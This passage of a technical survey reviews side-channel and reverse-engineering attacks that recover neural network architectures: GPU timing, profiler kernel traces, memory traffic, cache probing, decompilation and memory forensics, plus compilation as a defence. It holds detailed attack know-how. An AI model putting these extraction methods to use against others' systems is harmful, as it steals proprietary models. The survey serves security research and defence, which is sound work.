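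The number of tiles that a GPU can process at once causes a larger rounding effect. An A100 can process 108 tiles of 256 by 128 at once, according to NVIDIA's guide as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Wave Quantization WMMA*. A 109th tile has to wait for a second wave. If 2,048 tokens pass through a layer, they fill eight rows of tiles. Every output width from 1,792 to 3,456 columns then needs 112 to 216 tiles, which takes two waves and therefore about the same time. That range includes the common widths 2,048, 2,560 and 3,072.

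Varying the input length can separate these three widths, because each needs a second wave at a different length. On this simplified count, the jump comes after 1,536 tokens for a width of 2,048, after 1,280 tokens for 2,560 and after 1,024 tokens for 3,072. The observer needs to know the tile size to predict these jumps, and kernel names often include it. The method can fail if the library switches to another tile size as the input grows.

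### Finding layers without an operator trace

The calculations so far assume a separate duration for each layer. An observer without an operator trace has to find out where one layer ends and the next begins.

In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021), Banerjee, Wei and colleagues used memory traffic to find the boundaries between a network's layers. They ran six image networks on a programmable chip configured as an AI accelerator, added a counter for the bytes it read from memory, and sampled the counter 250,000 times a second. The accelerator loads a layer's weights in bursts, and the size and number of bursts depend on the layer's dimensions. The method found 73.9% of the layer boundaries overall. It did worst on ResNet-50, where only a third of the boundaries it reported were real, partly because some ResNet layers are very short.

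The same experiment measured how well execution time alone identifies layers. Given perfect layer boundaries, it classified 82.6% of layers correctly, and a trained classifier that also used the bandwidth pattern reached 95.3%. In AlexNet and VGG-11, whose layers all take different times, execution time was enough to identify every layer. Errors increased in deeper networks with identical neighbouring layers. The experiment represents a strong attacker, a malicious cloud operator who can read a precise counter and has profiled the possible layers in advance.

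Horváth and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from the Jetson Nano's GPU instead of reading a counter. To locate the boundaries between layers, they ran a network of three fully connected layers, removed the layers and activation functions one at a time, and compared the recordings. The same method would work with run times, but it requires an identical device on which the observer can run any network, and they demonstrated it only on this very small network.

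Their main experiment identified whole networks, not individual layers. They recorded 15 well-known image networks, and a classifier identified the correct one in 99% of 900 test recordings. It could choose only from those 15, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same device. Total run time was enough to tell apart the three versions of DenseNet. But MobileNetV3small took about as long as MobileNetV2, and NASNet took about as long as EfficientNetB4. NASNet's signal looked different from EfficientNetB4's, which run time alone would not have shown.

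### Inferring depth from total time

A remote client usually sees only the total time for a request. In a network that runs its layers in sequence, this is the sum of the layers' times plus overheads, so the effects of depth and width are mixed together. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) reports that total time is hard to predict even for someone who knows the architecture, because kernel launches, synchronisation and scheduling between layers all contribute. An attacker has the harder task of inferring the architecture from the total time.

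Duddu and colleagues tried to infer a network's depth, its number of layers, from its running time. They timed 100 networks of various depths and sizes on an Intel Xeon server processor and fitted several statistical models to the results. For three image classifiers with 9, 11 and 13 layers, the most accurate model predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. They count all three as correct because they always round up, but ordinary rounding would have given 10 for the network with 11 layers. The model's mean squared error was 3.77, or a typical error of about two layers, so the three correct results probably make the method look more reliable than it is.

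Their data also show that width makes it harder to infer depth from timing. Variants of VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights, took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds. Variants of VGG19, which has 19, took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds, so a time of 0.7 seconds could belong to either. Input size also affects the time. A VGG network took 0.44 seconds on 28-by-28 greyscale images and 0.64 seconds on 32-by-32 colour images.

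This method requires the attacker to have the same processor as the target. Duddu and colleagues ran all their tests locally, with a clock that ignores unrelated processes. A remote client has no such clock and would have to subtract network delays, which the paper discusses but doesn't test. Knowing the depth also doesn't determine the layer sizes. An automated search at the inferred depth found substitutes whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the originals', but the substitute for a network with 309,290 parameters had 535,114.

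*Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) describes the total time for a language model request as the time to process the prompt plus a constant time for each output token after the first. A client can find both values by timing requests with the same prompt and different output lengths.

The time per output token depends mainly on the total number of weights, as in the worked example. A model with 24 blocks of width d = 1,024 and 12d² weights per block reads about 604 MB per token, which takes 604 microseconds at 1 TB per second. Six blocks of width 2,048 would take the same time, because the total depends on Ld², where L is the number of blocks. For very long prompts, attention dominates and the time depends on Ld instead. Dividing Ld² by Ld would give the width. But a commercial server processes many requests together and often spreads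 a model over several GPUs, so the client would have to know a great deal about the server to use this calculation.

Ellis and colleagues use the long-prompt relationship, but they don't rely on timing for the width. They estimate it from the probabilities that some services return with each output token. For the depth, they request very short outputs for prompts of different lengths ℓ and fit the equation:

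T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

T is the time until the response arrives. The constants β and α come from models whose architecture is known. Substituting the estimated width and solving for L gives the depth. The number of parameters can then be calculated from the width and depth, assuming the model has a typical design.

Tests of the method covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Given an accurate width, the average error in both depth and parameter count was about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For a model with 32 layers, that error would give an estimate of about 15 or 49 layers. Some estimates were closer, such as the depth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was off by about 16%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%.

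The method needs prompts long enough for attention to dominate. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model of width d, a standard block with 12d² weights uses 24ℓd² operations to multiply by those weights and 4ℓ²d for attention. Attention therefore requires as many operations as the wethe weight multiplications only when the prompt length is six times the model's width, or about 24,600 tokens for a width of 4,096. Ellis and colleagues report poor results for two Granite models that could not accept long enough inputs. The Qwen3.5 models also needed a different β from the others, and the researchers haven't tested the method across different server configurations. The method currently gives an outsider a rough idea of a model's scale, which is much less than an operator trace would reveal.

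### Identifying the type of architecture from cached prompts

Response times can sometimes reveal what type of network a service runs, even when they don't reveal its layer sizes. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. Some servers store the keys and values they computed for a recent prompt, so they respond faster to a new prompt that begins the same way. The researchers first sent random prompts of 5,000 tokens, then timed prompts that shared the first 95% but ended differently. They compared these times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind.

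Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at eight providers, including in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts text into a list of numbers and whose architecture OpenAI had not published. A server can reuse the stored beginning of a prompt only if each token depends solely on the tokens before it, as in a decoder-only transformer. In an encoder, each token depends on the whole prompt, so a new ending would make all the stored values useless. The model's output changed when the ending changed, so the server wasn't just returning a stored answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model, if it is a transformer, is decoder-only.

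The researchers had to send each prompt to OpenAI's model 25 times before they could detect caching, possibly because requests went to servers with separate caches. OpenAI has since stopped sharing this cache between organisations, but the inference about architecture requires only that a server caches a user's own prompts. The test can also miss caching that does occur. DeepSeek's service confirmed in its responses that it had used the cache, yet the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. They also tested Llama models of several sizes and found no clear relationship between size and how easily they could detect caching, so the result for OpenAI's model does not indicate its width or depth.

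## Identifying a known architecture from a summary profile

An aggregate profile may be distinctive enough for an observer to recognise a network they have profiled before. In this method, called closed-set identification, the observer compares the new profile with those of a fixed list of candidates and picks the best match. The observer can't use the profile to reconstruct a network layer by layer, because it omits the order of the kernels and the shapes of the arrays.

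InferNet applies this idea to NVIDIA GPUs. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) described its first version, which covered 36 image networks from PyTorch. In the 2026 revision, Anwar and colleagues expanded the coverage to 90 models from PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### Kernel names as fingerprints

Both versions use nvprof, an NVIDIA command-line profiler that lists every kernel a program launches. The names of NVIDIA's kernels often indicate how the kernels work. In `volta_sgemm_128x64_tn`, `volta` is the GPU generation, `s` means single precision, `gemm` means general matrix multiplication, `128x64` is the tile size, and `tn` means that the kernel transposes the first input matrix but not the second.

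Convolution kernels reveal more because a convolution can be computed in several ways. *perf4sight*, which models the resources needed to train image networks on small GPUs, describes three common methods. One copies patches of the image into a large matrix and multiplies it by the filters. A kernel with `implicit_convolve_sgemm` in its name does the same multiplication without storing the large matrix. A kernel with `winograd` in its name uses a method that needs fewer multiplications when the filters are small, typically 3 by 3.

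The library chooses among these kernels partly by layer shape, so the mix of kernel names depends on the architecture. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues print part of a profile of GoogLeNet, an image network, after ten inferences on a Quadro RTX 8000. The table below lists its three main computing kernels, with shortened names.

| Kernel | Operation | Calls in ten inferences | Calls per inference | Average time (µs) |
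|---|---|---|---|---|
| `implicit_convolve` | Convolution | 370 | 37 | 34.61 |
| `winograd_128x128` | Convolution | 190 | 19 | 28.97 |
| `bn_fw_inf` | Batch normalisation | 570 | 57 | 2.67 |

Batch normalisation rescales the output of a convolution. PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet has 57 convolutions, each followed by one batch normalisation, which matches the 57 calls in the profile. Of the convolutions, 37 have 1-by-1 filters, 19 have 3-by-3 and one has 7-by-7. The first two rows also have counts of 37 and 19, so the library appears to have chosen a kernel by filter size. The 7-by-7 convolution presumably ran on one of the dozen or so kernels outside these rows.

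These counts rule out many candidates. ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions, and the plain version of VGG-16 has 13 and no batch normalisation. The counts don't show that GoogLeNet arranges most of its convolutions in parallel branches, so an observer needs a reference profile to recover the complete architecture from them.

In aggregate mode, nvprof also reports the times of the fastest and slowest calls to each kernel and the kernel's share of total GPU time. These two times give a rough idea of how much the layers vary. In the GoogLeNet profile, the fastest call to the first kernel took about 15 microseconds and the slowest about 60, but the profile doesn't show which layer made which call.

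### Training the classifier

The attacker begins by profiling the candidate models. Anwar and colleagues used 56 image networks and 4 language models from PyTorch's libraries, plus 24 image networks and 6 language models for TensorFlow. They profiled each model 20 times, using a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000 GPU. Each profile covered ten inferences, run on one input at a time. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had avoided batches in the first version because an attacker would not control the victim's batch size.

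Each profile becomes a row of 849 numbers, called features. Of these, 447 describe GPU kernels, 375 describe calls from the CPU to CUDA, and 27 describe hardware signals such as clock speed, temperature and power draw. If a network never launches a kernel, its profile has no times for that kernel. The researchers fill such gaps with the average from the other profiles and add an indicator, which is 1 if the kernel appeared and 0 otherwise. They then rescale the features, because raw values range from hundredths of a millisecond to tens of thousands of milliwatts.

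A classifier learns to predict the architecture from these rows. The most accurate classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether a kernel's total time exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained the forest on 15 profiles per model and tested it on the remaining five.

To identify an unknown model, the attacker runs it once under nvprof and gives the profile to the classifier. This took less than a minute in the 2023 tests.

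### Accuracy on familiar GPUs

The random forest identified every held-out profile correctly. With hardware signals alone, accuracy was at most 61.3%, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 architectures but well below the accuracy with kernel features. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues had found that a random forest using hardware signals could classify its training profiles perfectly and still misidentify 40% of new ones. Temperature and power depend partly on what the card was doing beforehand, so the classifier had probably learned details of particular runs.

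Very few features are necessary. The researchers ranked them by repeatedly training a random forest and discarding the least useful. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% with the best three. In the 2023 version, these were:

- the total time in a kernel that compares numbers element by element
- the average time per call of the batch-normalisation kernel
- the total time in a convolution kernel.

A simple calculation shows why so few numbers can be enough. Suppose a kernel's total time ranges from 1 to 100 milliseconds across the candidates, and repeated measurements of the same network stay within 2% of its usual value. The number of intervals that fit into that range without overlapping is:

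ln(100) / ln(1.02 / 0.98) ≈ 115

One feature could therefore separate more than 100 networks if their times were evenly spread. The times of real networks cluster, especially among variants of the same design, but the second and third features help separate networks that overlap in the first.

The measurements are so repeatable that the attacker needs few of them. Using the best 25 features, most of the 2023 classifiers were as accurate when trained on one profile per candidate as on 38. Each profile took about 45 seconds, so an attacker could cover all 36 networks in about 27 minutes.

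After training the classifier, the researchers also retrained the victim models to sort images into 10 classes instead of 1,000, which alters the weights and the size of the last layer. With three features, the 2023 random forest still identified all 36. Other classifiers sometimes did worse with more features. Naive Bayes, which estimates a typical value and spread of each feature for every architecture, identified 97% with three features but only 67% with all 230 kernel features unrelated to memory. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to the features that the smaller last layer affects.

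Random forest and naive Bayes also identified all 36 networks in the 2023 test after pruning removed the least important half of the weights. This kind of pruning only sets individual weights to zero, and PyTorch still multiplies by the zeros. The kernels therefore do the same work, which makes the test almost a repeat of the one with retrained weights. Pruning whole channels would make the layers smaller and change their times.

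Other researchers had already identified networks from hardware measurements. DeepPeep (Jha, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) also uses three features of an aggregate GPU profile, but observes the victim during training. Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues studied small devices in 2022. Horváth and colleagues' electromagnetic attack on the Jetson Nano belongs to the same group because its classifier also chose from a fixed list of architectures.

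| Study | Signal | What it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Aggregate GPU profile during training, plus power draw over time | The family of a compact network, but not the member, from kernel features alone |
| Patwari and colleagues | Activity over time, including memory use, on devices whose CPU and GPU share memory | The architecture, with difficulty when candidates are similar |
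| Horváth and colleagues | Electromagnetic emissions | One of 15 networks, with 99% accuracy |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | Aggregate GPU profile during inference | One of 36 networks, with 100% accuracy |
| Anwar and colleagues | Aggregate GPU profile during inference | One of 60 networks, with 100% accuracy |

The descriptions of the first two studies come from O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, who were comparing them with their own work. The accuracies also depend on how similar the candidates are. InferNet often has to distinguish similar architectures, because its list includes eight versions of EfficientNet and four sizes of VGG with and without batch normalisation.

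### Moving to another GPU or framework

Accuracy falls when the attacker's reference profiles come from a different GPU. When Anwar and colleagues trained naive Bayes on one of the two cards and tested it on the other, it identified 71% to 75% of models correctly. In the 2023 version, the random forest did much worse than naive Bayes, identifying 42% correctly when trained on one card and 44% when trained on the other.

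Most of the wrong answers were still in the correct family, which naive Bayes named for 97% of the networks in the 2023 test. This would be expected if the main problem was the difference in speed between the cards. A network takes longer on the slower T4, so its times resemble those of a larger member of the same family on the RTX 8000. But the two machines also had different versions of CUDA, and the test can't separate the effect of the card on accuracy from that of the software.

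Changing the framework reduces accuracy more. A classifier trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow profiles, or the reverse, correctly identified only 58% to 64% of models. The two frameworks implement many operators with different kernels, so some features that identify a network in one may be absent in the other.

Training on a mixture of profiles restored the accuracy in both cases. An attacker who knows the victim's card and framework can also use matching reference profiles, and the victim's profile often reveals both. The hardware section of the GoogLeNet profile includes the name of the card. Some PyTorch kernels have names that begin with `_ZN2at6native`, an encoded reference to the part of PyTorch that implements its operators. The attacker therefore mainly needs access to the same model of GPU, which is easy to get if cloud companies rent it out.

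### Which GPUs nvprof still supports

The T4 and the RTX 8000 both belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, so InferNet's cross-GPU test provides little evidence about newer hardware. Turing is also the newest generation that nvprof supports. NVIDIA added tracing for Turing in CUDA 10.0, and announced in the CUDA 11.0 notes that nvprof would not work on devices of compute capability 8.0 or higher, which rules out the A100 and all later GPUs.

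NVIDIA also marked the tool for removal in CUDA 12.8 and, according to the *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* release notes, removed it in version 13.0. An attacker who wants to repeat the published method exactly needs a Turing or older card and an older toolkit.

This limits the tool more than the method. NVIDIA directs users to Nsight Systems for tracing and Nsight Compute for detailed kernel measurements. Anyone can calculate the same totals, averages, minimums and maximums from a trace that contains kernel names and durations. But new GPUs run different kernels, so the attacker would have to collect new reference profiles, and the accuracy could differ. In 2023, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues listed other profilers and a wider range of GPUs as future work.

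### Networks outside the list

The 100% accuracy applies to a narrower set of models than the total of 90 suggests. The main results cover the 60 PyTorch models. The full list of 90 also represents only about 66 architectures, because 23 of the 24 TensorFlow image networks and the language model XLM-RoBERTa also appear among the PyTorch models.

The training and test profiles also come from the same models: for each architecture, the classifier is trained on 15 recordings of a program and tested on five more recordings of it. This shows that profiles are repeatable and that the listed networks differ from one another, but not how well the classifier would work with a different input size, a new library version or another program on the same GPU. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers made sure nothing else was using the card. The tests with retrained and pruned models are more independent,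 but those models differ mostly in their weights, which have little effect on a GPU's running time.

The most important limit is that the victim's architecture has to be on the list. A classifier of this kind always returns one of the candidates, so an attacker who profiled a completely new network would copy the wrong design. A classifier could instead return no answer when no candidate fits well, but its designer would have to choose how poor a match to accept and test that choice on unlisted networks.

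O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because companies have an incentive to use the best published architectures instead of developing their own. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, reporting that developers often build proprietary models by extending open ones, but it also shows that these models can differ substantially from the originals. Its main example is a drone's vision model based on YOLOv5, an open object detector. The developer had added nine classes of code and changed or added eleven functions. If YOLOv5 were on the list, closed-set identification might name it as the base model, but it could not describe those changes.

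The language models on InferNet's list are also old, mostly from 2018 and 2019. Gemma, Google's family of open models, is the main exception. To identify a fine-tuned version of a recent open model, an attacker would have to profile recent open models on the software companies use to serve them.

### Decompiling the program instead

The strongest objection to InferNet is that the attacker in its experiments could try to decompile the victim's program instead of profiling it. The attacker already has the program as an executable file, and decompiling would convert its machine code back into a readable description of the network. If this worked, it would reveal the weights as well as the architecture, and would not require a list of candidates.

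O'Brien Weiss and colleagues reply that profiling works whatever form the program takes. It needs no source code, and scrambling the code or encrypting the stored data doesn't change the kernels that run. The profile is also quick to make. This reply is strongest if decompilation is difficult or unreliable.

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, a decompiler for neural networks that have been compiled into stand-alone programs. BTD uses machine learning to recognise the operators, runs the program to find how they connect, and analyses the code symbolically to recover dimensions and weights. The recovered weights are nearly identical to the originals, and a program compiled from the recovered network behaves like the original.

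In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) criticise BTD's tests on grounds similar to those that apply to InferNet. They found that about 58% of BTD's training data for the compiler TVM also appeared in the test data, as did 18% for the compiler GLOW. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it made many errors, especially on programs from compiler versions it had not seen. BTD also handles only x86 processors.

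Their own decompiler uses a language model to recognise operators from the decompiled code, along with measurements of the program as it runs. Shapes are easy to recover from TVM's programs because the code for each operator checks the dimensions of its inputs. In one example, the checks directly reveal an array of 1×28×28×28×4, which means 112 channels, in blocks of four, on a 28-by-28 image.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 common networks. It correctly identified 99.2% of operators in the programs compiled with TVM and 97.6% in those compiled with GLOW. After the tool had corrected its errors, the models it recovered from the 88 programs with ordinary weights were as accurate as the originals. The other eight programs used quantised weights, which store each number with fewer bits. The models recovered from these were only functionally similar to the originals,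 with an average top-1 accuracy of 72%.

These results don't transfer directly to InferNet's victims, which are PyTorch and TensorFlow programs that call NVIDIA's libraries. These Python programs have a different weakness, because the model has to be in memory while it runs. Oygenblik and colleagues built ZEN, a tool for forensic investigators that takes a copy of a computer's memory and recovers the model's layers, connections and weights, along with the Python code that implements them. In their tests, ZEN matched all 21 models to the correct base model, even when developers had customised up to 83% of a model.

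Encrypting the model file doesn't prevent this, since the program has to decrypt the model to use it. But ZEN depends on an intact memory image, hardware that doesn't encrypt memory, and a victim that uses a common framework.

An attacker who controls the machine may not need a memory image. In the 2023 EZClone paper, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues replaced a program's PyTorch library with a version that behaved identically but had its profiler switched on. They converted the resulting trace into PyTorch code and reconstructed all the image networks they tested. This method can recover architectures that are not on any list, because the detailed trace includes layer settings that an aggregate profile leaves out.

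How serious the objection is therefore depends on the attacker's rights. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues originally called nvprof's need for administrator rights its biggest drawback, but argued that a customer who runs a licensed program on their own computer already has them. Such a customer can also copy the file, inspect the memory or replace a library, any of which could reveal more than an aggregate profile.

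In the 2026 revision, Anwar and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary account, though they don't claim that such an account always allows profiling. This assumption makes a better case for the method if the attacker can start the program but can't read its file or memory. The experiments don't establish that nvprof would work under those conditions.

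## Reconstructing an unknown network, and what compilers do to the trace

A closed-set classifier can identify only the networks on its list. Reconstruction instead builds a description of the order, connections and sizes of the network's layers. The attacker still needs a list, but of layer types, which can combine into networks that nobody has profiled before.

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind for GPUs. It assumes an attacker who physically possesses one device, such as a self-driving car's computer, and knows nothing about the network inside it. Recovering the network from that device exposes every other device that runs the same network. DeepSniffer recognises seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling (which shrinks an image by summarising neighbouring pixels), addition, and concatenation (which joins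 several arrays into one).

### From kernels to layers

The main difficulty is that layers and kernels don't correspond one to one. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports that a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels. A single convolution can launch more than ten, depending on which of seven methods NVIDIA's library uses.

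DeepSniffer describes each kernel by five features:

- how long it runs
- how much data it reads from memory
- how much data it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, where the previous kernel's writes count as the input
- how many kernels back it has to reach for its oldest input.

These features don't reliably identify a kernel. Batch normalisation and ReLU, for example, both read an array and write another of the same size. A classifier that classified each kernel separately got about 30% of kernels wrong on average, and more than half in deeper networks.

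Context helps because designers follow conventions. They usually put normalisation and an activation function after a convolution, and rarely follow a convolution directly with a fully connected layer. Hu and colleagues borrowed the standard tools of speech recognition because it has a similar structure, combining the sound of each syllable with the likelihood of each word sequence.

To identify the layers, a recurrent network, which carries information forward along a sequence, first estimates the probability that each kernel belongs to each of the seven layer types. A decoder then searches for the layer sequence with the highest total probability. It can merge neighbouring kernels into one layer, so ten kernels may become one convolution. Training minimises −log P(L\*|X), where X is the sequence of kernel features and L\* is the true sequence of layers.

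The researchers generated 8,500 random networks and ran them in PyTorch on an NVIDIA K40 GPU. They used 80% for training and the rest for validation, then tested the method on published networks. The random networks follow the usual conventions, such as a ReLU after every convolution. A victim network that broke these conventions would probably be harder to reconstruct.

### Connections and sizes

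DeepSniffer infers the connections between layers from memory addresses. Inference doesn't change the weights or the input image, so the network writes and later reads back only the arrays that pass between layers. DeepSniffer compares the addresses each layer reads with those that earlier layers wrote, and treats any overlap as a connection. If a layer still has no successor, DeepSniffer connects it to the next one in the sequence.

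A cache could hide some of this traffic, but little of it where branches meet. By the time an addition runs, one of its inputs has usually left the cache. Hu and colleagues measured cache misses on more than 98% of an addition's reads and more than 50% of a concatenation's. The method can also detect a connection from only part of each array's addresses.

The size estimates start from the ReLU layers, which also miss the cache on more than 98% of reads. The amount of data a ReLU reads is therefore almost exactly the size of its input array. DeepSniffer passes this size on to the neighbouring layers and then looks for dimensions that fit. For a square image of width v, filters of width f, padding p and stride s, the output width w and the output array's size A are:

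w = ⌊(v + 2p − f)/s⌋ + 1

A = w²c′

Here c′ is the number of output channels, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For the first block of ResNet-18, DeepSniffer estimated an array of 803,008 numbers. The true size is 112×112×64, or 802,816, so the estimate was 0.02% too high.

Even an accurate size doesn't determine the dimensions, because 224×224×16 and 56×56×256 also equal 802,816. Hu and colleagues assume a stride of one, try common filter widths and choose at random among the solutions. With a 224-by-224 input and padding that preserves its size, a stride of one gives 16 channels, but the real layer has a stride of two and 64 channels. They accept such errors because reconstructions with imprecise sizes still helped them craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause wrong answers.

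### Error rates

Hu and colleagues score a reconstruction by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted layer sequence into the true one. They divide this by the length of the true sequence to get the error rate. The table lists the results for published networks.

| Network | What the attacker observes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
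| AlexNet | Times and data volumes | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | Times and data volumes | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Times, data volumes and addresses | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Times, data volumes and addresses | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Times, data volumes and addresses | 0.068 |
| NASNet (large) | Times, data volumes and addresses | 0.144 |

ResNet-152 has a little over 500 layers by this way of counting, so its error rate corresponds to about 35 mistakes. Many mistakes are minor. In ResNet-18, DeepSniffer missed one batch normalisation and added one ReLU, neither of which affects the size of any array. But the error rate measures only the order and types of the layers, so a reconstruction could score perfectly and still have wrong connections or the wrong number of channels.

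The method tolerates random noise fairly well. Adding up to 30% noise to the kernel features raised the average error rate from 0.08 to 0.16.

### What a profiler can supply

Hu and colleagues designed DeepSniffer for an attacker who probes the wires between the GPU and its memory, but in these experiments they took the execution times and data volumes from the GPU's performance counters instead. The 2019 version names nvprof as the tool. A profiler that can read those counters therefore supplies the first four of the five features.

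The fifth feature and the connections between layers depend on memory addresses, which performance counters don't record. On random networks with shortcuts and concatenations, the average error rate in predicting the layer sequence was about 0.12 without addresses and 0.10 with them, so addresses help only slightly. They are mainly useful for showing how branches connect. An attacker with only a profiler can reconstruct a network that runs as a simple chain, but has to guess the connections in a branching one.

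A profiler usually also records kernel names, which DeepSniffer doesn't use. These names would immediately distinguish a batch normalisation from a ReLU, so a full profile of an uncompiled network should reveal its layer sequence with fewer errors than DeepSniffer makes.

*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) describes a similar method, UMProbe, for systems in which the CPU and GPU share a unified memory. UMProbe also predicts the layer sequence from kernel features with a speech-recognition decoder. It estimates sizes using reads from the GPU's L2 cache instead of main memory, because a kernel can't bypass that cache. The estimate therefore depends less on layers that happen to miss the cache.

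### One block before and after fusion

DeepSniffer learns how one framework and one library turn layers into kernels, but a compiler changes that translation. For example, a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU might process a 56-by-56 image with 64 channels. The convolution has 64 filters, each 3 by 3, and every number takes four bytes. Each array between the layers holds 200,704 numbers, or 0.80 MB, and the filters hold 36,864 weights, or 0.15 MB. The table assumes one kernel per operator before fusion and ignores caching.

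| Kernel | Reads (MB) | Writes (MB) | Possible readings without a kernel name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfused, first | 0.95 | 0.80 | Convolution |
| Unfused, second | 0.80 | 0.80 | Batch normalisation or activation |
| Unfused, third | 0.80 | 0.80 | Batch normalisation or activation |
| Fused | 0.95 | 0.80 | Convolution, with or without normalisation and activation |

In an unfused trace, an observer can see two layers after the convolution and infer from the usual order that they are normalisation and an activation. If the compiler fuses all three into one kernel, the observer sees only that kernel, which could be a convolution alone or a convolution with normalisation, an activation, or both.

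The compiler has removed the normalisation as a separate computation. At inference, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so the compiler can include it in the weights:

γ(Wx − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)Wx + (β − γμ/σ)

W is the filter matrix, x is the input, and γ, β, μ and σ are constants from training. The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with rescaled weights and a bias, so measuring its running time or memory traffic cannot show whether the developer wrote a normalisation layer.

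Fusion also removes the separate ReLU kernel, which DeepSniffer needs as the starting point for its size estimates. An observer with exact data volumes can still recover the sizes. The previous kernel's writes give the size of the input array. Subtracting this from the fused kernel's reads gives the number of weights, and the fused kernel's writes give the size of the output. For square images and filters of odd width, the only solution that doesn't skip pixels is the correct one, with 3-by-3 filters that map 64 channels to 64 on a 56-by-56 image. Real counters are less exact, because a cache absorbs some reads and a kernel may read the same data twice.

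The example also shows that error rates can be misleading. If a tool reports "convolution" for the fused kernel and the researcher compares this with the original three layers, two are missing and the error rate is 0.67, even though the tool has identified the step that accounts for nearly all the computation.

### The AutoTVM experiment

Hu and colleagues suggested the TVM compiler as a defence, since its optimisations might make the kernels harder to learn. Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Compilation as a Defense* with AutoTVM, TVM's automatic tuner. AutoTVM generates different versions of a kernel, times them on the target GPU and uses the results to choose which versions to try next. The researchers tuned four networks for up to 500 trials on an A100, recorded their kernels with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler and gave the recordings to DeepSniffer.

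They measured fidelity, the similarity between the predicted and actual architecture on a scale from 0 to 1. After 500 tuning trials, fidelity fell from 0.1678 to 0.1013 for the image network DenseNet-121 (a relative reduction of 39.6%) and from 0.2220 to 0.1259 for the object detector YOLOv4 (43.3%). Tuning all four networks at every number of trials took 83 GPU-hours.

In *Compilation as defense* (2025), the security company Mindgard, where one of the researchers also works, recommends treating compilation as a security control. The experiment supports this only weakly, because DeepSniffer was already failing before any tuning. Its fidelity of 0.22 is far below what its original error rates suggest, although the two measures may not be directly comparable.

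TVM had already compiled the zero-trial models, so compilation may have caused much of that failure. But the setup also differed from the original in its GPU, software version and profiler, and the paper includes no uncompiled model on the A100. The paper also defines fidelity only in general terms, so the scoring problem from the worked example may account for part of the low baseline.

The paper doesn't mention retraining DeepSniffer on TVM's kernels, which a determined attacker would do. The results show that an attack trained on one kind of kernel makes errors on another kind, but not that the new kernels contain less information about the architecture.

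### Attacks that learn the compiler's patterns

In *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024), Sun, Jiang and colleagues train on compiled networks from the start. They agree that earlier methods fail once TVM has fused a network's operators. A recurrent network with attention first learns TVM's fusion patterns from GPU traces and predicts which operations the kernels contain. A second model learns how operations follow one another and predicts the sequence of layers.

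According to the paper's abstract, the method outperforms earlier extraction techniques and is the first of its kind to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks. The abstract gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how close the method comes to DeepSniffer's accuracy on uncompiled networks. The method addresses the main weakness of the AutoTVM experiment by treating fusion as a pattern to learn.

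Retraining may not require a new model each time. *Peering Inside the Black Box* describes ModelSpy, which reconstructs architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic signals, captured from several metres away, even through walls. It uses transfer learning to adapt an already trained model to new architectures.

In *DeepCache* (2024), Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue that some optimisations make operators easier to tell apart. Several of them had worked on the decompiler BTD, but here they assume an attacker without the victim's program file. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same CPU, which repeatedly fills parts of the cache and checks which of its data the victim has displaced. Earlier cache attacks of this kind relied on mathematical libraries that the attacker and victim shared. Compilation blocks those attacks because compiled programs contain their own code for each operator.

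The new weakness comes from the way compilers use the cache. They split arrays into blocks that fit in the cache and process one block at a time. The best block size depends on the layer's dimensions. In one example, the compiler splits a convolution's 256 output channels into eight blocks of 32. For an output 14 pixels high, the outer loop runs 8 × 14 = 112 times. With 128 output channels and the same block size, it would run 56 times.

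DeepCache measures the cache pattern within a loop and how many times the pattern repeats, then looks up the closest match in a database of known operators. Liu and colleagues collected 372 operators from 30 image networks and kept the two test networks out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of operator types and settings, such as filter width and channel count, that DeepCache recovered. The L1 cache is small and belongs to one processor core, while all cores share the much larger last-level cache.

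| Compiler and network | Types, L1 | Settings, L1 | Types, last-level | Settings, last-level |
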